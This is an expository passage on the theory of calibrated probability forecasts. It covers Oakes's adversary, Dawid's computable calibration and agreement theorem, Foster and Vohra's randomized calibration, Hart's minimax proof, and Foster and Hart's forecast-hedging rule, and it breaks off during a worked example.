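Oakes imagined an adversary who works out each day's forecast from the record so far and then makes it rain with a different probability. If the forecast is x, the probability of rain is f(x), where

f(x) = x + ½ for 0 ≤ x ≤ ½

f(x) = 1 − x for ½ < x ≤ 1

| Forecast x | 0% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain f(x) | 50% | 80% | 100% | 30% | 0% |

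For forecasts up to 50%, rain is more likely than the forecaster says, and for higher forecasts it is less likely, so f(x) never equals x. If the forecaster says 30% on infinitely many days, those days behave like independent trials with an 80% chance of rain, so in the long run it rains on 80% of them. The same reasoning works for every other forecast the forecaster uses infinitely often.

The jump at ½ is essential. If f were continuous, its graph would meet the diagonal at some value, and a forecaster could stay calibrated by always announcing that value.

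This argument has a small gap, which a cruder adversary closes. The argument treats each forecast value separately, so it doesn't cover a forecaster who never repeats one. Suppose the forecasts are 51%, 50.5%, 50.33% and so on, approaching 50% from above. Oakes's adversary answers with rain probabilities of 49%, 49.5%, 49.67% and so on. The difference shrinks to zero, so this forecaster passes any test that compares the frequency of rain in a band of forecasts with the average forecast there.

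### Rain if the forecast is below 50%

This adversary makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, credits the sequence to Oakes, although Oakes's page contains only the random version. The proof that it works takes three lines:

- If the forecast x is below ½, it rains, and the outcome exceeds the forecast by 1 − x, which is more than ½.
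- If the forecast x is ½ or more, it stays dry, and the outcome falls short of the forecast by x, which is at least ½.
- All the days in a bin have the same forecast, so their errors have the same sign and cannot cancel. The cumulative calibration error is therefore at least T/2, and the average calibration error at least ½.

No adversary can guarantee more than this, because a forecaster who says 50% every day never has an average error above ½. The smallest cumulative error that a deterministic forecaster can guarantee over T days is therefore exactly T/2.

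The adversary has to do little, for example, to make the forecaster from Dawid's coin model miscalibrated. This forecaster gives rain a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r wet days out of n.

| Day | Wet days so far | Forecast | Weather | Outcome minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | dry | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 | wet | +0.67 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | dry | −0.50 |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 | wet | +0.60 |
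| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | dry | −0.50 |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 3/7 | wet | +0.57 |

The weather alternates between dry and wet days. Every day with a 50% forecast is dry and all the rest are wet, so the cumulative error is about 3.3 after six days. Most people would spot the pattern within a week or two, but this forecaster never spots it, because the forecasts ignore the order of the days.

A rule that forecasts 0% and 100% in turn would predict this sequence perfectly. More generally, if a program can compute the first forecaster's forecasts, a second program can use them to predict the adversary's weather without error. Every sequence has some rule that is calibrated on it. But the second program is also deterministic, so its forecasts are miscalibrated on some other sequence.

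### What the adversary needs to know

The adversary must know the forecast before choosing the weather. If a deterministic forecaster uses only past weather, anyone who knows the rule can work out the whole sequence before the first day, as in the table. An oblivious adversary can therefore make the forecasts as badly calibrated as an adaptive one can. The theorem requires only that the bad sequence be possible, so the adversary need not be a real opponent. Something like it could occur when people react to a published forecast, for example if drivers avoid a road because they heard that it would probably be jammed.

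Randomizing forecasts does not help if the adversary sees each forecast before acting, as Belot points out. Foster and Hart compare this to a game in which a player's best strategy is to randomize, but randomizing stops working once the opponent can see the move before responding. If the adversary must act before the draw, the three-line proof fails at its first step, and Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomized forecaster can then be calibrated against any sequence.

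V'yugin found a limit to what randomized forecasts can achieve. Suppose that the forecaster draws each forecast from a fixed grid, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. The adversary works out the chance that the draw will exceed 50%, keeps the day dry if that chance is more than one half, and makes it rain otherwise. Mixing the two grid values nearest the middle still leaves an error, because they are a full step apart. To measure the error, add it up separately for forecasts above 50% and for the rest, and divide each total by the number of days so far. V'yugin's bound implies that at least one of these two averages keeps returning to about a quarter of the grid's spacing or more, which is 2.5 percentage points in this example. To bring the error to zero, the forecaster must keep making the grid finer.

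The proof also relies on grouping days by the exact forecast. If a forecaster alternates between 49.9% and 50.1%, it rains on every 49.9% day and on none of the others, so the average calibration error is about ½. But a listener who ignores the difference between the two numbers hears "about 50%" every day and sees rain on half the days. Even a deterministic forecaster can succeed under measures that treat nearly equal forecasts alike.

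### The printed comments

The journal printed comments by Dawid and by Mark Schervish with Oakes's paper. Dawid's comment, "The Impossibility of Inductive Inference", gave a different proof. He still held to the conclusion in *On Individual Risk* (2014), where he wrote that it would be nice to have an algorithm that turned past weather into calibrated forecasts whatever the future weather, but that in general this is impossible.

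Schervish went further than Oakes. According to Belot, he showed that there are uncountably many sequences on which no computable forecaster (one whose rule a computer program could follow) is calibrated. He concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability."

A single sequence can defeat every computable rule because there are only countably many programs, so the rules can be put in one infinite list. The adversary picks the weather against the first rule for a while, then against the second, then the first again, and keeps adding rules while returning to each one infinitely often. If each stretch is long enough to outweigh everything before it, no rule's average errors can converge to zero. The adversary can also leave a sparse set of days free, such as days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, without affecting the long-run averages. Different choices of weather on those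 days give uncountably many sequences.

### Calibration on every computable selection

In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), Dawid instead took one sequence of outcomes as given and asked which forecasts are calibrated on it. Far too many forecasts pass the ordinary calibration test. If wet and dry days alternate, for example, both a constant 50% forecast of rain and a perfect forecast pass.

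Dawid therefore reused the inspector from his 1982 theorem, who decides before each day whether it will count. The inspector may now select days by any rule that a computer program can apply to the forecaster's information, such as every second day or only the Tuesdays after two wet days. Forecasts are computably calibrated if, for every such rule that selects infinitely many days, the average of outcome minus forecast over those days tends to zero. The constant 50% forecast fails this test when the inspector selects only the odd days.

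If the inspector could use any list of dates, not just those a program can produce, only forecasters who became practically perfect could pass. For any sequence of weather, some list contains exactly the wet days, and an inspector who happened to use it would find rain on every date. In general, no program can produce that list.

The restriction also makes the standard fair to a coherent forecaster. By the 1982 theorem, such a forecaster assigns probability zero to failing on any one selection. There are only countably many programs, and countably many zeros add up to zero, so the forecaster assigns probability one to passing on all the selections together. This would not follow for an uncountable collection.

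### Why two forecasters who pass must agree

Dawid proved that if two forecasters work from the same information and are both computably calibrated on the same weather, the difference between their forecasts tends to zero.

If the gap between the two forecasts did not shrink to zero, there would be some margin, say 10 percentage points, by which they differed on infinitely many days. Either A or B would be higher on infinitely many of those days. Say it is A. The inspector can then select exactly the days on which A's forecast exceeds B's by more than 10 points. A program can do this because it can compute both forecasts the evening before. If both forecasters pass, the frequency of rain on the selected days must approach both A's average forecast and B's. But those averages always differ by more than 10 points, so the forecasters cannot both pass.

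The proof never refers to a true probability of rain, and it doesn't need repeated trials of the same event.

The argument also has a finite version. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, consider two models that predict outcomes for people in a fixed population. Suppose the models' predictions differ by more than 10 percentage points for 20% of the people. As in Dawid's proof, we can split these people by which model gives the higher number, and the larger group contains at least 10% of the population. The models' average predictions for that group differ by more than 10 points, so at least one is more than 5 points away from the group's actual rate.

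We then shift that model's predictions for the group by the amount of the miss. This lowers its Brier score by the group's share of the population times the squared miss, which is at least 0.10 × 0.05² = 0.00025. If a large disagreement remains, we can repeat the step. Brier scores cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must stop, and they stop only when the models differ by more than 10 points on less than 20% of the people. Roth and colleagues show that the procedure also works when the group rates are estimated from a sample, and that the sample size needed does not depend on the models' complexity.

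This result is more useful than Dawid's because it limits how much disagreement can remain and shows how to remove it. But it assumes a stable population, while Dawid's result allows any sequence of outcomes.

### Different information, different probabilities

The agreement theorem requires both forecasters to have the same information. In a climate where it rains on 80% of the days that follow a wet day, a forecaster who knows only the past weather says 80% on the evening of each wet day. Another forecaster also has a barometer, which is falling on half of those evenings and steady on the rest. It rains the next day 95% of the time when the barometer is falling and 65% of the time when it is steady.

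The forecaster with the barometer says 95% or 65%, and these average 80%. Both forecasters can be computably calibrated relative to what they know. They need not agree, because a program that sees only past weather can neither pick out the evenings with a falling barometer nor reproduce the forecasts based on it. Dawid proved that the averages match in general. On the days when the less informed forecaster says 40%, for example, the better informed one's forecasts may vary, but their average must approach 40%.

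With enough information, every forecast might be 0% or 100%. Dawid saw this as an advantage, because people who believe the world is deterministic can still say 40% when they don't know the causes. In an extreme case from Roth and colleagues, God tossed a fair coin for every day before the start of time and fixed the weather accordingly. Rain on any given day is then either certain or impossible, but the records look just like those of a climate with a 50% chance of rain every day. Any computably calibrated forecasts based on past weather approach 50% with probability one, and no program can produce God's perfect forecasts.

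### Probabilities for single events

Dawid argued in 1985 that the agreed values can count as the correct, objective forecasts for the sequence that actually occurred, which would give meaning to "the" probability of a one-off event. He later acknowledged that the theory does much less than that.

The theorem determines forecasts only in the limit. If we replaced a successful forecaster's first million forecasts with zeros, the long-run averages would be the same and the forecaster would still pass. The theorem therefore cannot determine the chance of rain tomorrow or on any other particular day. For the same reason, two forecasters who both pass can disagree by 10 points or more on only finitely many days, but that number of days can be arbitrarily large.

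On Schervish's sequences no computable forecaster passes, so there are also no forecasts to agree on, and the theory supplies no probabilities. Dawid replied that computable Bayesian forecasters give those sequences probability zero, but this reply relies on the same built-in certainty that had troubled him in 1982. Even where suitable forecasts exist, Oakes's result means that no single algorithm can find them on every sequence.

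The events must also form a single sequence. Weather has a natural order, but Dawid noted that the results of many students who each take and retake many exams do not. Ordering those results in different ways could lead to incompatible requirements.

Another problem comes from the theory of random sequences that Dawid drew on. Richard von Mises and his successors called a sequence of coin tosses random if every computable selection of tosses has the same limiting frequency of heads. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that some sequences meet this standard even though tails are ahead of heads after every toss. With a fair coin, the lead would keep switching between heads and tails. A forecaster who said 50% every day could therefore be computably calibrated in a climate where dry days always outnumbered wet ones, though by a shrinking fraction of all days. Roth and colleagues report that Dawid knew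 of this defect and suggested basing calibration on a stricter definition of randomness.

Even where none of these problems arises, the agreed number may be only a group average. Dawid's example is a scale that sorts offenders into nine categories by their risk of further violence. If the forecaster knows only the category, the forecasts that pass are those that match each category's reoffending rate. An offender's "individual" risk is then the rate for everyone in his category, and it would change if the forecaster learned something else about him.

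By 2014 Dawid had concluded that calibration yields individual risks only "at infinity", and he wrote of objective individual risks that "there are no such things!" He proposed a more modest approach for a parole board that wants to know whether a prisoner will be violent. A forecaster should give the odds at which they would bet, and the board should check such forecasts against the outcomes of many cases. If the forecasts pass a range of tests, the board can have limited confidence in the next forecast and may expect it to be close to those of other forecasters who have passed. The forecaster may choose to ignore some details about the prisoner, because forecasts based on a few characteristics are easier to get right on average.

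The finite version leaves a similar difficulty. Suppose two models agree to within one point on 99% of people, and Kasey is among the other 1%. Roth and colleagues admit that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability and can promise only that few people are in his position. An institution could therefore feasibly send such cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours the person.

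## Foster, Vohra and Hart: random forecasts can be calibrated against any sequence

Oakes's adversary can make any deterministic forecaster miscalibrated. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), the statistician Dean Foster and the economist Rakesh Vohra treated forecasting as a game against Nature and showed that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated against any sequence.

More precisely, there is a randomized forecasting rule whose average calibration error is below any fixed ε > 0 with probability tending to one as the number of days grows, whatever the adversary does. The adversary may be adaptive and may know the rule. The forecaster needs no knowledge of meteorology, because the rule uses only past forecasts and outcomes.

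Foster and Vohra wrote up the result in a technical report in 1991, but it took seven years to appear in a journal. Hart (2023) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that they got many rejections without review, on the grounds that the result "cannot be true". Foster (1999) acknowledges in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* that the original proof was very long. By then others had found shorter proofs, and Foster added another.

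Mark Schervish had already hinted at the value of randomizing in his comments on Oakes's paper. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote his observation that it is harder for nature to make many forecasters look bad at once than to make one look bad. A randomized forecaster is in effect many forecasters, one for each possible draw, and weather that is bad for one draw may be good for another.

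The result also applies to repeated games, in which each player may try to forecast the other's next move. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) proved that if both players make calibrated forecasts and always choose a best reply to them, their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, an umpire privately recommends a move to each player, and neither can gain by disobeying if the other obeys, as with drivers following traffic lights at a crossroads.

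Calibration is enough because it makes a player's average forecast match the opponent's play over the rounds in which the player chose a particular move. That move was a best reply to the forecast in each of those rounds, so it was also a best reply to the average forecast, and therefore to what the opponent did. The guarantee holds against every opponent, so each player can be calibrated whatever the other does.

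### A proof from regret

The 1997 paper includes a short version of Foster and Vohra's own proof, which relies on squared errors like those in the Brier score. In the earlier 100-day record, the squared errors on the 50 days with a 30% forecast, 20 of them wet, add up to 12.5. If the forecaster had said 40% each time, they would have added up to 12. The difference of 0.5 is the forecaster's regret for saying 30% rather than 40%.

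Suppose the forecast is x on n days and the event occurs on a fraction f of them. Replacing x with f on those days would reduce the total squared error by n(f − x)², so a large calibration error produces a large regret. A forecaster who keeps every regret small compared with the total number of days therefore becomes calibrated, as long as the grid of possible forecasts has a value close to every possible f.

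To keep the regrets small, the forecaster works them all out each evening, counting negative ones as zero, and chooses the probabilities for the next draw so that they balance. For every forecast i on the grid, two quantities must be equal:

- the probability of i, times the sum of the regrets for saying i rather than each other forecast
- the sum, over every other forecast j, of the probability of j times the regret for saying j rather than i

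Foster and Vohra call these flow conservation equations because they have the same form as the equations for water flowing between tanks when each tank loses as much as it gains. The duality theorem of linear programming shows that a solution always exists.

Suppose the only possible forecasts are 30% and 70%, the regret for saying 30% rather than 70% is 4, and the regret for saying 70% rather than 30% is 2. Then 4 × P(30%) must equal 2 × P(70%), so the forecaster says 30% with probability ⅓ and 70% with probability ⅔. If it rains, a 30% forecast has a squared error of 0.49 and a 70% forecast has one of 0.09, a difference of 0.40. If it stays dry, the two errors swap. Averaged over the random choice of forecast, the regrets change as follows.

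| | Regret for 30% rather than 70% | Regret for 70% rather than 30% | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| After a wet day | 4.13 | 1.73 | 20.09 |
| After a dry day | 3.87 | 2.27 | 20.09 |

The sum of squares barely changes whether it rains or stays dry. If the forecaster had simply said 70%, a dry day would have raised the sum to 21.76.

With any fixed grid, the balancing lets the sum of squared regrets grow by at most a fixed amount each day. After T days the sum is therefore at most proportional to T, and each regret is at most proportional to √T, so the regret per day shrinks to zero. The forecaster can then make the grid finer, slowly enough to keep the regrets small. The proof gives a procedure whose most involved step is inverting a matrix.

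### Von Neumann's theorem

The game theorist Sergiu Hart found a much shorter proof in 1995, at a lecture Foster gave at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Foster and Vohra included it in their 1998 paper under the heading "An argument of Sergiu Hart", and Hart later published a full version with explicit numbers.

The proof uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It concerns games in which two players have opposite interests and each has finitely many pure strategies. A pure strategy is a complete plan of what to do in every situation that could arise. A mixed strategy is a random choice among such plans, with fixed probabilities. Hart puts the theorem in an unusual form, which for a forecaster who wants a small error becomes:

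- Suppose that for every mixed strategy of the adversary, the forecaster has a reply with an expected error of at most v.
- Then the forecaster has a single mixed strategy with an expected error of at most v against every strategy of the adversary.

In the first statement, the forecaster learns the adversary's strategy before choosing a reply, so the reply can depend on it. In the second, the forecaster must choose without knowing the strategy. The second statement doesn't normally follow from the first, just as one key needn't open every lock even though every lock has a key.

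Matching pennies shows why the minimax theorem needs mixed strategies. You and an opponent each choose heads or tails, and you win if the choices match. If you know that the opponent will choose heads with probability 60%, you can choose heads and win 60% of the time. Whatever the opponent's probabilities, you can win at least half the time by choosing the side they are more likely to choose. The theorem then implies that a single strategy wins at least half the time against every opponent, and tossing a fair coin does. Without randomizing, the theorem would fail, because you could always win if you knew the opponent's choice, but neither heads nor tails wins against both choices.

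The number of pure strategies must also be finite. Suppose each player names a whole number and the higher number wins. If you know your opponent's probabilities, you can name a number large enough to win 99% of the time. But no single mixed strategy does this against every opponent, since an opponent who knew your probabilities could do the same to you.

To see why the theorem is true, suppose that the adversary has only two pure strategies. Each of the forecaster's strategies then has an expected error against each of them, and we can plot the two errors as a point on a graph. If the forecaster mixes two strategies, the new point lies on the line segment between the old ones, so the points form a convex region. If no strategy keeps both errors at or below v, this region does not meet the quadrant where both errors are at most v, so a straight line separates the two.

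The slope of that line gives the probabilities of a mixed strategy for the adversary. Against this mixed strategy, every strategy of the forecaster has an expected error above v, which contradicts our assumption that the forecaster has a good reply to every mixed strategy. With more than two pure strategies, the graph has more dimensions and a flat surface replaces the line.

### Forecasting as a finite game

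To apply the theorem, Hart fixes the horizon T and restricts the forecaster to a grid of N possible forecasts. For every possible record of past weather and forecasts, a pure strategy for the adversary specifies wet or dry weather, and one for the forecaster specifies a forecast from the grid. Each side has finitely many strategies because there are finitely many possible records. The payoff is the average calibration error after T days.

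In this game, a player with a mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random before the first day. Our randomized forecaster makes a separate random choice each evening, but Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two methods are equivalent when the players forget nothing.

It is now enough to find a good reply for a forecaster who knows the adversary's mixed strategy. This forecaster doesn't know which plan the adversary drew, but can work out each evening the probability of rain from the strategy and the record so far. For example, suppose the adversary tosses a fair coin before the first day and makes it rain every day if the coin lands heads and never if it lands tails. The probability of rain is 50% on the first day and 100% after one wet day.

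The obvious reply is to announce this probability. Dawid's coherent forecaster does the same, but here the distribution Π really generates the weather, so the forecaster's confidence in being calibrated is justified. Foster and Vohra explained the result in the same way in 2011. If Nature had a mixed strategy that the forecaster couldn't beat, a forecaster who was told the strategy could use it to forecast. We still have to round the probability to the grid and work out how much error is left.

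### Why N³ days are enough

Hart uses the grid 1/(2N), 3/(2N), …, (2N − 1)/(2N). With N = 10, the possible forecasts are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. If the probability of rain is p, the forecaster announces the nearest grid value c, which is at most 1/(2N) away. With a for the outcome (1 or 0), the error on a day splits into two parts:

a − c = (a − p) + (p − c)

The second part comes from rounding and is at most 1/(2N) on any day, so it adds at most that much to the average calibration error, however long the record.

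The first part is luck. The forecaster chooses the bin before the outcome, so the variances within each bin add up as they did in Dawid's proof, and each is at most ¼. If a bin is expected to contain n days, the expected square of its total luck is at most n/4, so the expected absolute value of that total is at most ½√n.

The N bins contain T days altogether. The sum of the square roots is largest when the days are spread evenly, with T/N in each bin, so luck adds at most

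N × ½√(T/N) = ½√(NT)

to the expected cumulative error, or ½√(N/T) to the average. Together, the two parts give

expected average error ≤ 1/(2N) + ½√(N/T)

A finer grid reduces the rounding error, but it also spreads the same days over more bins, which leaves fewer days in each for good and bad luck to cancel. For 1,000 days, the bounds are:

| Number of forecasts N | Rounding | Luck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
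| 5 | 10.0% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 3.1% | 6.3% | 9.4% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 11.2% | 12.2% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% |

When T = N³, each part is 1/(2N) and the total is 1/N. A forecaster who knows the adversary's strategy can achieve this bound whatever the strategy is. By the minimax theorem, there is therefore a single randomized forecaster whose expected average error after N³ days is at most 1/N against every adversary.

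With N = T^(1/3), the average error is at most T^(−1/3), so the cumulative error over the horizon T is at most T × T^(−1/3) = T^(2/3). The table shows that a slightly finer grid does better, but the best choice of N lowers the bound by only about 5% and leaves the exponent unchanged.

Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, note that the 1998 paper stated its results only for the limit as T goes to infinity, but that Hart's argument directly implies the T^(2/3) rate. Later work showed that the exponent can be lowered, which had been an open question for more than two decades according to *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026).

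### From 1,000 days to 760

For an expected error of 10%, the bound requires 1,000 daily forecasts, or a little under three years. An error of 5% requires 8,000 days, about 22 years, and an error of 1% requires a million days, or more than 2,700 years.

Hart also gives a sharper version, which uses the fact that the variance p(1 − p) reaches ¼ only when p is 50% and is much smaller near 0% and 100%. In the 5% bin, p is at most 10%, so the variance is at most 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The limits for the next four bins are 0.16, 0.21, 0.24 and 0.25, and the five bins above 50% mirror these. The ten limits add up to 1.9, while the simpler proof in effect uses ten times ¼, or 2.5. The bound on luck becomes √(1.9/T), which falls to 5% after 760 days. For large N, the reduction in days approaches one third, so about ⅔N³ days are enough.

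If the forecaster uses the more natural values 0%, 10%, …, 100%, there are 11 bins, so the simpler bound requires 1,100 days instead of 1,000.

### Why rounding needs N³ days and other replies may not

The proof overestimates the rounding forecaster's error by at most a constant factor. Hart shows this with an adversary who spreads the probabilities of rain evenly between 0 and 1, so that each of the N bins gets about T/N days. Chance shifts the frequency of rain in a bin of n days by about 1/√n, so an error of 1/N requires about N² days in every bin, or N³ days in all.

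Qiao and Valiant use a similar example with the probabilities in increasing order. Over 1,000 days, the adversary sets the chance of rain at 10% for each of the first 100 days, 20% for each of the next 100 and so on up to 100% for the last 100, independently from day to day. A forecaster who uses multiples of 10% can announce the exact probability every day, so there is no rounding error. Random variation in the separate bins still adds up to an expected cumulative error of about 30 days.

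A coarser grid would reduce the error from luck, but a different adversary could then exploit the rounding. If the grid is 5%, 15%, 25% and so on, the adversary can make the chance of rain 9.9% every day. The forecaster rounds this to 5%, so every forecast is 4.9 points too low. With N evenly spaced forecasts, one adversary can force an average error of nearly 1/(2N) through rounding, and another can force one of about √(N/T) through luck. At least one of these errors is of order T^(−1/3) or more for every N, so a forecaster who always rounds the true probability cannot guarantee a total error below T^(2/3) by more than a constant factor.

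But the forecaster doesn't have to announce a probability close to the true one. Against the adversary with ten stretches, the forecaster can say 55% every day, the average chance of rain over the whole period. All the days then fall in one bin, so more rain than expected in one stretch can offset less than expected in another. The expected cumulative error falls to about 10 days.

| Horizon | Stretches | Error when announcing the true probability | Error when announcing the average every day |
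|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | about 30 days | about 10 days |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | about 3,100 days | about 330 days |

The first error grows like T^(2/3) and the second only like √T. The constant forecast therefore has the smaller calibration error, even though it is far less informative and the forecaster knows it is wrong on nearly every day. Qiao and Valiant point out that the same strategy works whenever the adversary fixes the probabilities in advance and draws the days independently.

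Hart's example therefore shows how much error the rounding reply can have, but it doesn't give a lower bound on the error of other forecasters. To prove such a bound, one must find an adversary against whom every reply has large error, including forecasts that differ from what the forecaster believes.

### Expected error and bad luck

Hart's bound applies to the expected error. In principle, a forecaster with an expected error of 10% could be perfectly calibrated nine times out of ten and as badly calibrated as possible the tenth time.

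We can rule this out by running the argument again with a different payoff, the probability that the average error exceeds 1/N. If a forecaster knows the adversary's strategy and rounds its forecasts, the variance bound above and Chebyshev's inequality show that this probability is at most N³/T. By the minimax theorem, some randomized forecaster can guarantee the same bound against every adversary. With N = 10, the probability of an average error above 10% is at most 1% after 100,000 days. *Internal Regret with Partial Monitoring. Calibration-Based Optimal Algorithms* (2011) also contains a high-probability guarantee for forecasters on any fixed grid.

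The guarantee also applies only to the error at the end of a horizon fixed in advance. To forecast indefinitely, the forecaster can play the 1,000-day game repeatedly. Each complete game adds at most 100 days to the expected cumulative error, because combining the bins of different games can cancel errors but never increase their total. An unfinished game adds at most 1,000 days, which matters less as the record grows.

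After enough games, the forecaster can switch to N = 11 and games of 1,331 days, then to N = 12, and so on. The expected average error then tends to zero, which gives Foster and Vohra's original theorem. The grid has to become finer because V'yugin's adversary can keep the error above zero on any fixed grid.

### If the adversary sees the draw

Hart's proof also shows why the guarantee fails if the adversary sees each day's draw. The adversary can then use Oakes's rule, "rain if today's forecast is below 50%". Even a forecaster who knows the rule has no good reply, because the probability of rain depends on the forecast and so can't be calculated and rounded beforehand. The minimax theorem still holds, but its premise is false for any v below one half.

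### A strategy too large to write down

Hart's proof shows that a good forecasting strategy exists but doesn't construct one. In principle we could find it by solving the finite game, but the game is enormous. Foster and Vohra count the forecaster's pure strategies in their 2011 paper. Over ten days, the forecaster might face 1,023 possible records of past weather, including the empty record before the first day. With ten possible forecasts for each, there are 10^1,023 pure strategies. For the 1,000-day game, the exponent has 302 digits.

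In 1997, Foster and Vohra praised the proof as particularly simple and short but called the resulting scheme impractical. They noted that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine had independently used the minimax theorem in a more elaborate proof that produced a practical scheme.

Hart's argument is still a quick way to find out what a forecaster can achieve before looking for an algorithm. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) applies it to a different measure of miscalibration, with a grid of multiples of 1/√T. A few lines show that a forecaster can keep the error on that measure from growing faster than √(T log T). The full proof then replaces the minimax step with an explicit, efficient algorithm.

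## Forecast hedging: a procedure that can be run by hand

Hart's minimax argument proves that a calibrated strategy exists but doesn't construct one, and Foster and Vohra's rule requires solving a system of equations every evening. Two papers published in 1999 presented simpler ways to choose each day's forecast. In 2021 Foster and Hart simplified the choice enough to make it by hand, using a table of past errors and a random draw. They call the method forecast hedging because today's error tends to offset past errors whatever the weather does.

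### Steering an average towards a target

Foster's 1999 proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1956. The theorem is about games that two players repeat indefinitely, where the payoff of each round is a vector, or list of numbers, rather than the single number in von Neumann's games. A target set of vectors is approachable if the first player has a strategy that makes the average payoff converge to the set, whatever the opponent does.

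Blackwell's theorem covers targets that are closed (they contain their own boundary) and convex (they contain the line segment between any two of their points). Such a target is approachable if and only if the first player, knowing the opponent's probabilities for the next round, could always find a reply whose expected payoff lies in the target.

The strategy steers the average payoff toward the target. Whenever the average lies outside the target, the player finds the nearest point of the target and draws a line through it, at right angles to the segment joining the two points. (If the payoff has more than two numbers, a flat surface replaces the line.) The player then picks probabilities that put the next expected payoff on the line or on the target's side of it, whatever the opponent does. If D is the distance from the average to the target after T rounds, (TD)² grows by at most a fixed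 amount per round in expectation, so D shrinks like 1/√T.

*A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (Mannor and Stoltz, 2009) applies the theorem to forecasting in about ten lines. The forecaster chooses from an evenly spaced grid of m values, such as 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and the payoff has one entry for each value. On a day with forecast x, the entry for x is the day's error and every other entry is zero. After T days, each entry of the average payoff is a bin's surplus or shortfall of rainy days divided by T, so the absolute values of the entries add up to the average calibration error.

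The target is the set of vectors whose absolute values add up to at most 1/(2m), the largest possible rounding error. A forecaster who knew the chance of rain could announce the nearest grid value, and the expected payoff would lie in the target. Blackwell's condition therefore holds, and the forecaster can bring the average calibration error down to 1/(2m) in the long run. Hart's proof uses the same observation, but Blackwell's theorem also gives a strategy. In Mannor and Stoltz's version, the forecaster finds each day's probabilities by solving a linear program.

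Foster had already given a more explicit rule for yes/no events. He divides the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals and forecasts only their midpoints. If the frequency of rain on the 15% days lies between 10% and 20%, that interval is in order. The rule has two cases:

- If some interval is in order, announce its midpoint.
- Otherwise, find two neighbouring intervals such that it has rained too often for the lower one and too rarely for the upper one, and draw one of their midpoints at random.

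The probabilities balance the lower interval's excess against the upper one's deficit. The two forecasts are adjacent, so, as Foster remarked, "the randomization only hides the last digit of the forecast." He thanked Hart for the proof and noted that the rule is almost identical to the first one he and Vohra found in 1991.

### Why the error grows like T^(2/3)

Foster did not work out how fast his rule becomes calibrated, but Mannor and Stoltz did for theirs. Blackwell's theorem uses Euclidean distance. Each day's payoff has only one nonzero entry, of size at most 1, so the distance to the target shrinks like 1/√T however many values the grid has.

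Calibration error adds up absolute values instead. For m numbers, the sum of the absolute values can be as much as √m times the square root of the sum of squares. The average calibration error can therefore exceed 1/(2m) by about √(m/T). Multiplying by T and ignoring constant factors gives a cumulative error of

√(mT) + T/m

The trade-off is the same as the one between luck and rounding in Hart's proof. With m = T^(1/3), both terms are T^(2/3).

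Mannor and Stoltz's result also covers events with more than two outcomes, but the grid then needs many more points. With three outcomes, such as rain, snow and dry weather, their bound on the average error shrinks roughly like T^(−1/4), instead of T^(−1/3) for two outcomes.

Gupta and Ramdas (2022) proved in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that no forecaster using a fixed grid can guarantee, against every adversary, that the excess over 1/(2m) shrinks faster than 1/√T. This bound does not determine the minimax rate, because a forecaster may choose a finer grid for a longer horizon.

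### A game that lasts one day

*An Easier Way to Calibrate* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) replaces Hart's game over the whole horizon with a new, small game every day. The forecaster first announces each grid value K times, so that every bin has some history. After that, the forecaster keeps a score, which is the sum over all bins of the bin's squared error times its number of days. Dividing this score by T gives the calibration term of the Brier score.

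In each day's game, the forecaster picks a grid value, the adversary picks wet or dry weather, and the payoff is the rise in the score. If the forecaster knew the chance of rain and announced the nearest grid value, the expected rise would be at most 1/(K + 1) plus the square of the rounding error. The first term is small because one more day barely changes the frequency of rain in a bin that already has K days.

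The minimax theorem implies that a forecaster who doesn't know the chance of rain can guarantee the same limit by choosing the forecast at random in some way. The score per day therefore stays small if K is large and the grid is fine. Each game has only m forecasts and two kinds of weather, so a computer can solve it easily. But Fudenberg and Levine gave no formula for the solution, writing that "our analysis does not reveal what this strategy is."

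### Foster and Hart's rule

Foster and Hart supply a formula for yes/no events. The forecaster uses the grid 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1 and tracks the error of each value, which is the observed frequency of rain in its bin minus the forecast. A value that the forecaster has never used counts as having zero error. Each evening:

1. If some value has zero error, announce it.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring values, the lower with a positive error and the upper with a negative one. Announce one of them at random, with probabilities that make the expected past error zero.

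Step 2 is always possible. It cannot rain on fewer than 0% of the days in the 0% bin, so that bin's error is never negative, and the error at 100% is never positive. If no error is zero, the errors start positive at the bottom of the grid and end negative at the top, so they must change sign somewhere in between.

To balance the errors, the forecaster must announce each of the two values with probability proportional to the size of the other's error. If the lower value has error e₁ and the upper value has error e₂, the forecaster announces the lower one with probability |e₂|/(|e₁| + |e₂|).

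Suppose N = 4 and the record after 34 days is as follows.

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Observed frequency | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1 | 25% | +0.25 |
| 25% | 8 | 4 | 50% | +0.25 |
| 50% | 10 | 4 | 40% | −0.10 |
| 75% | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | −0.125 |
| 100% | 4 | 3 | 75% | −0.25 |

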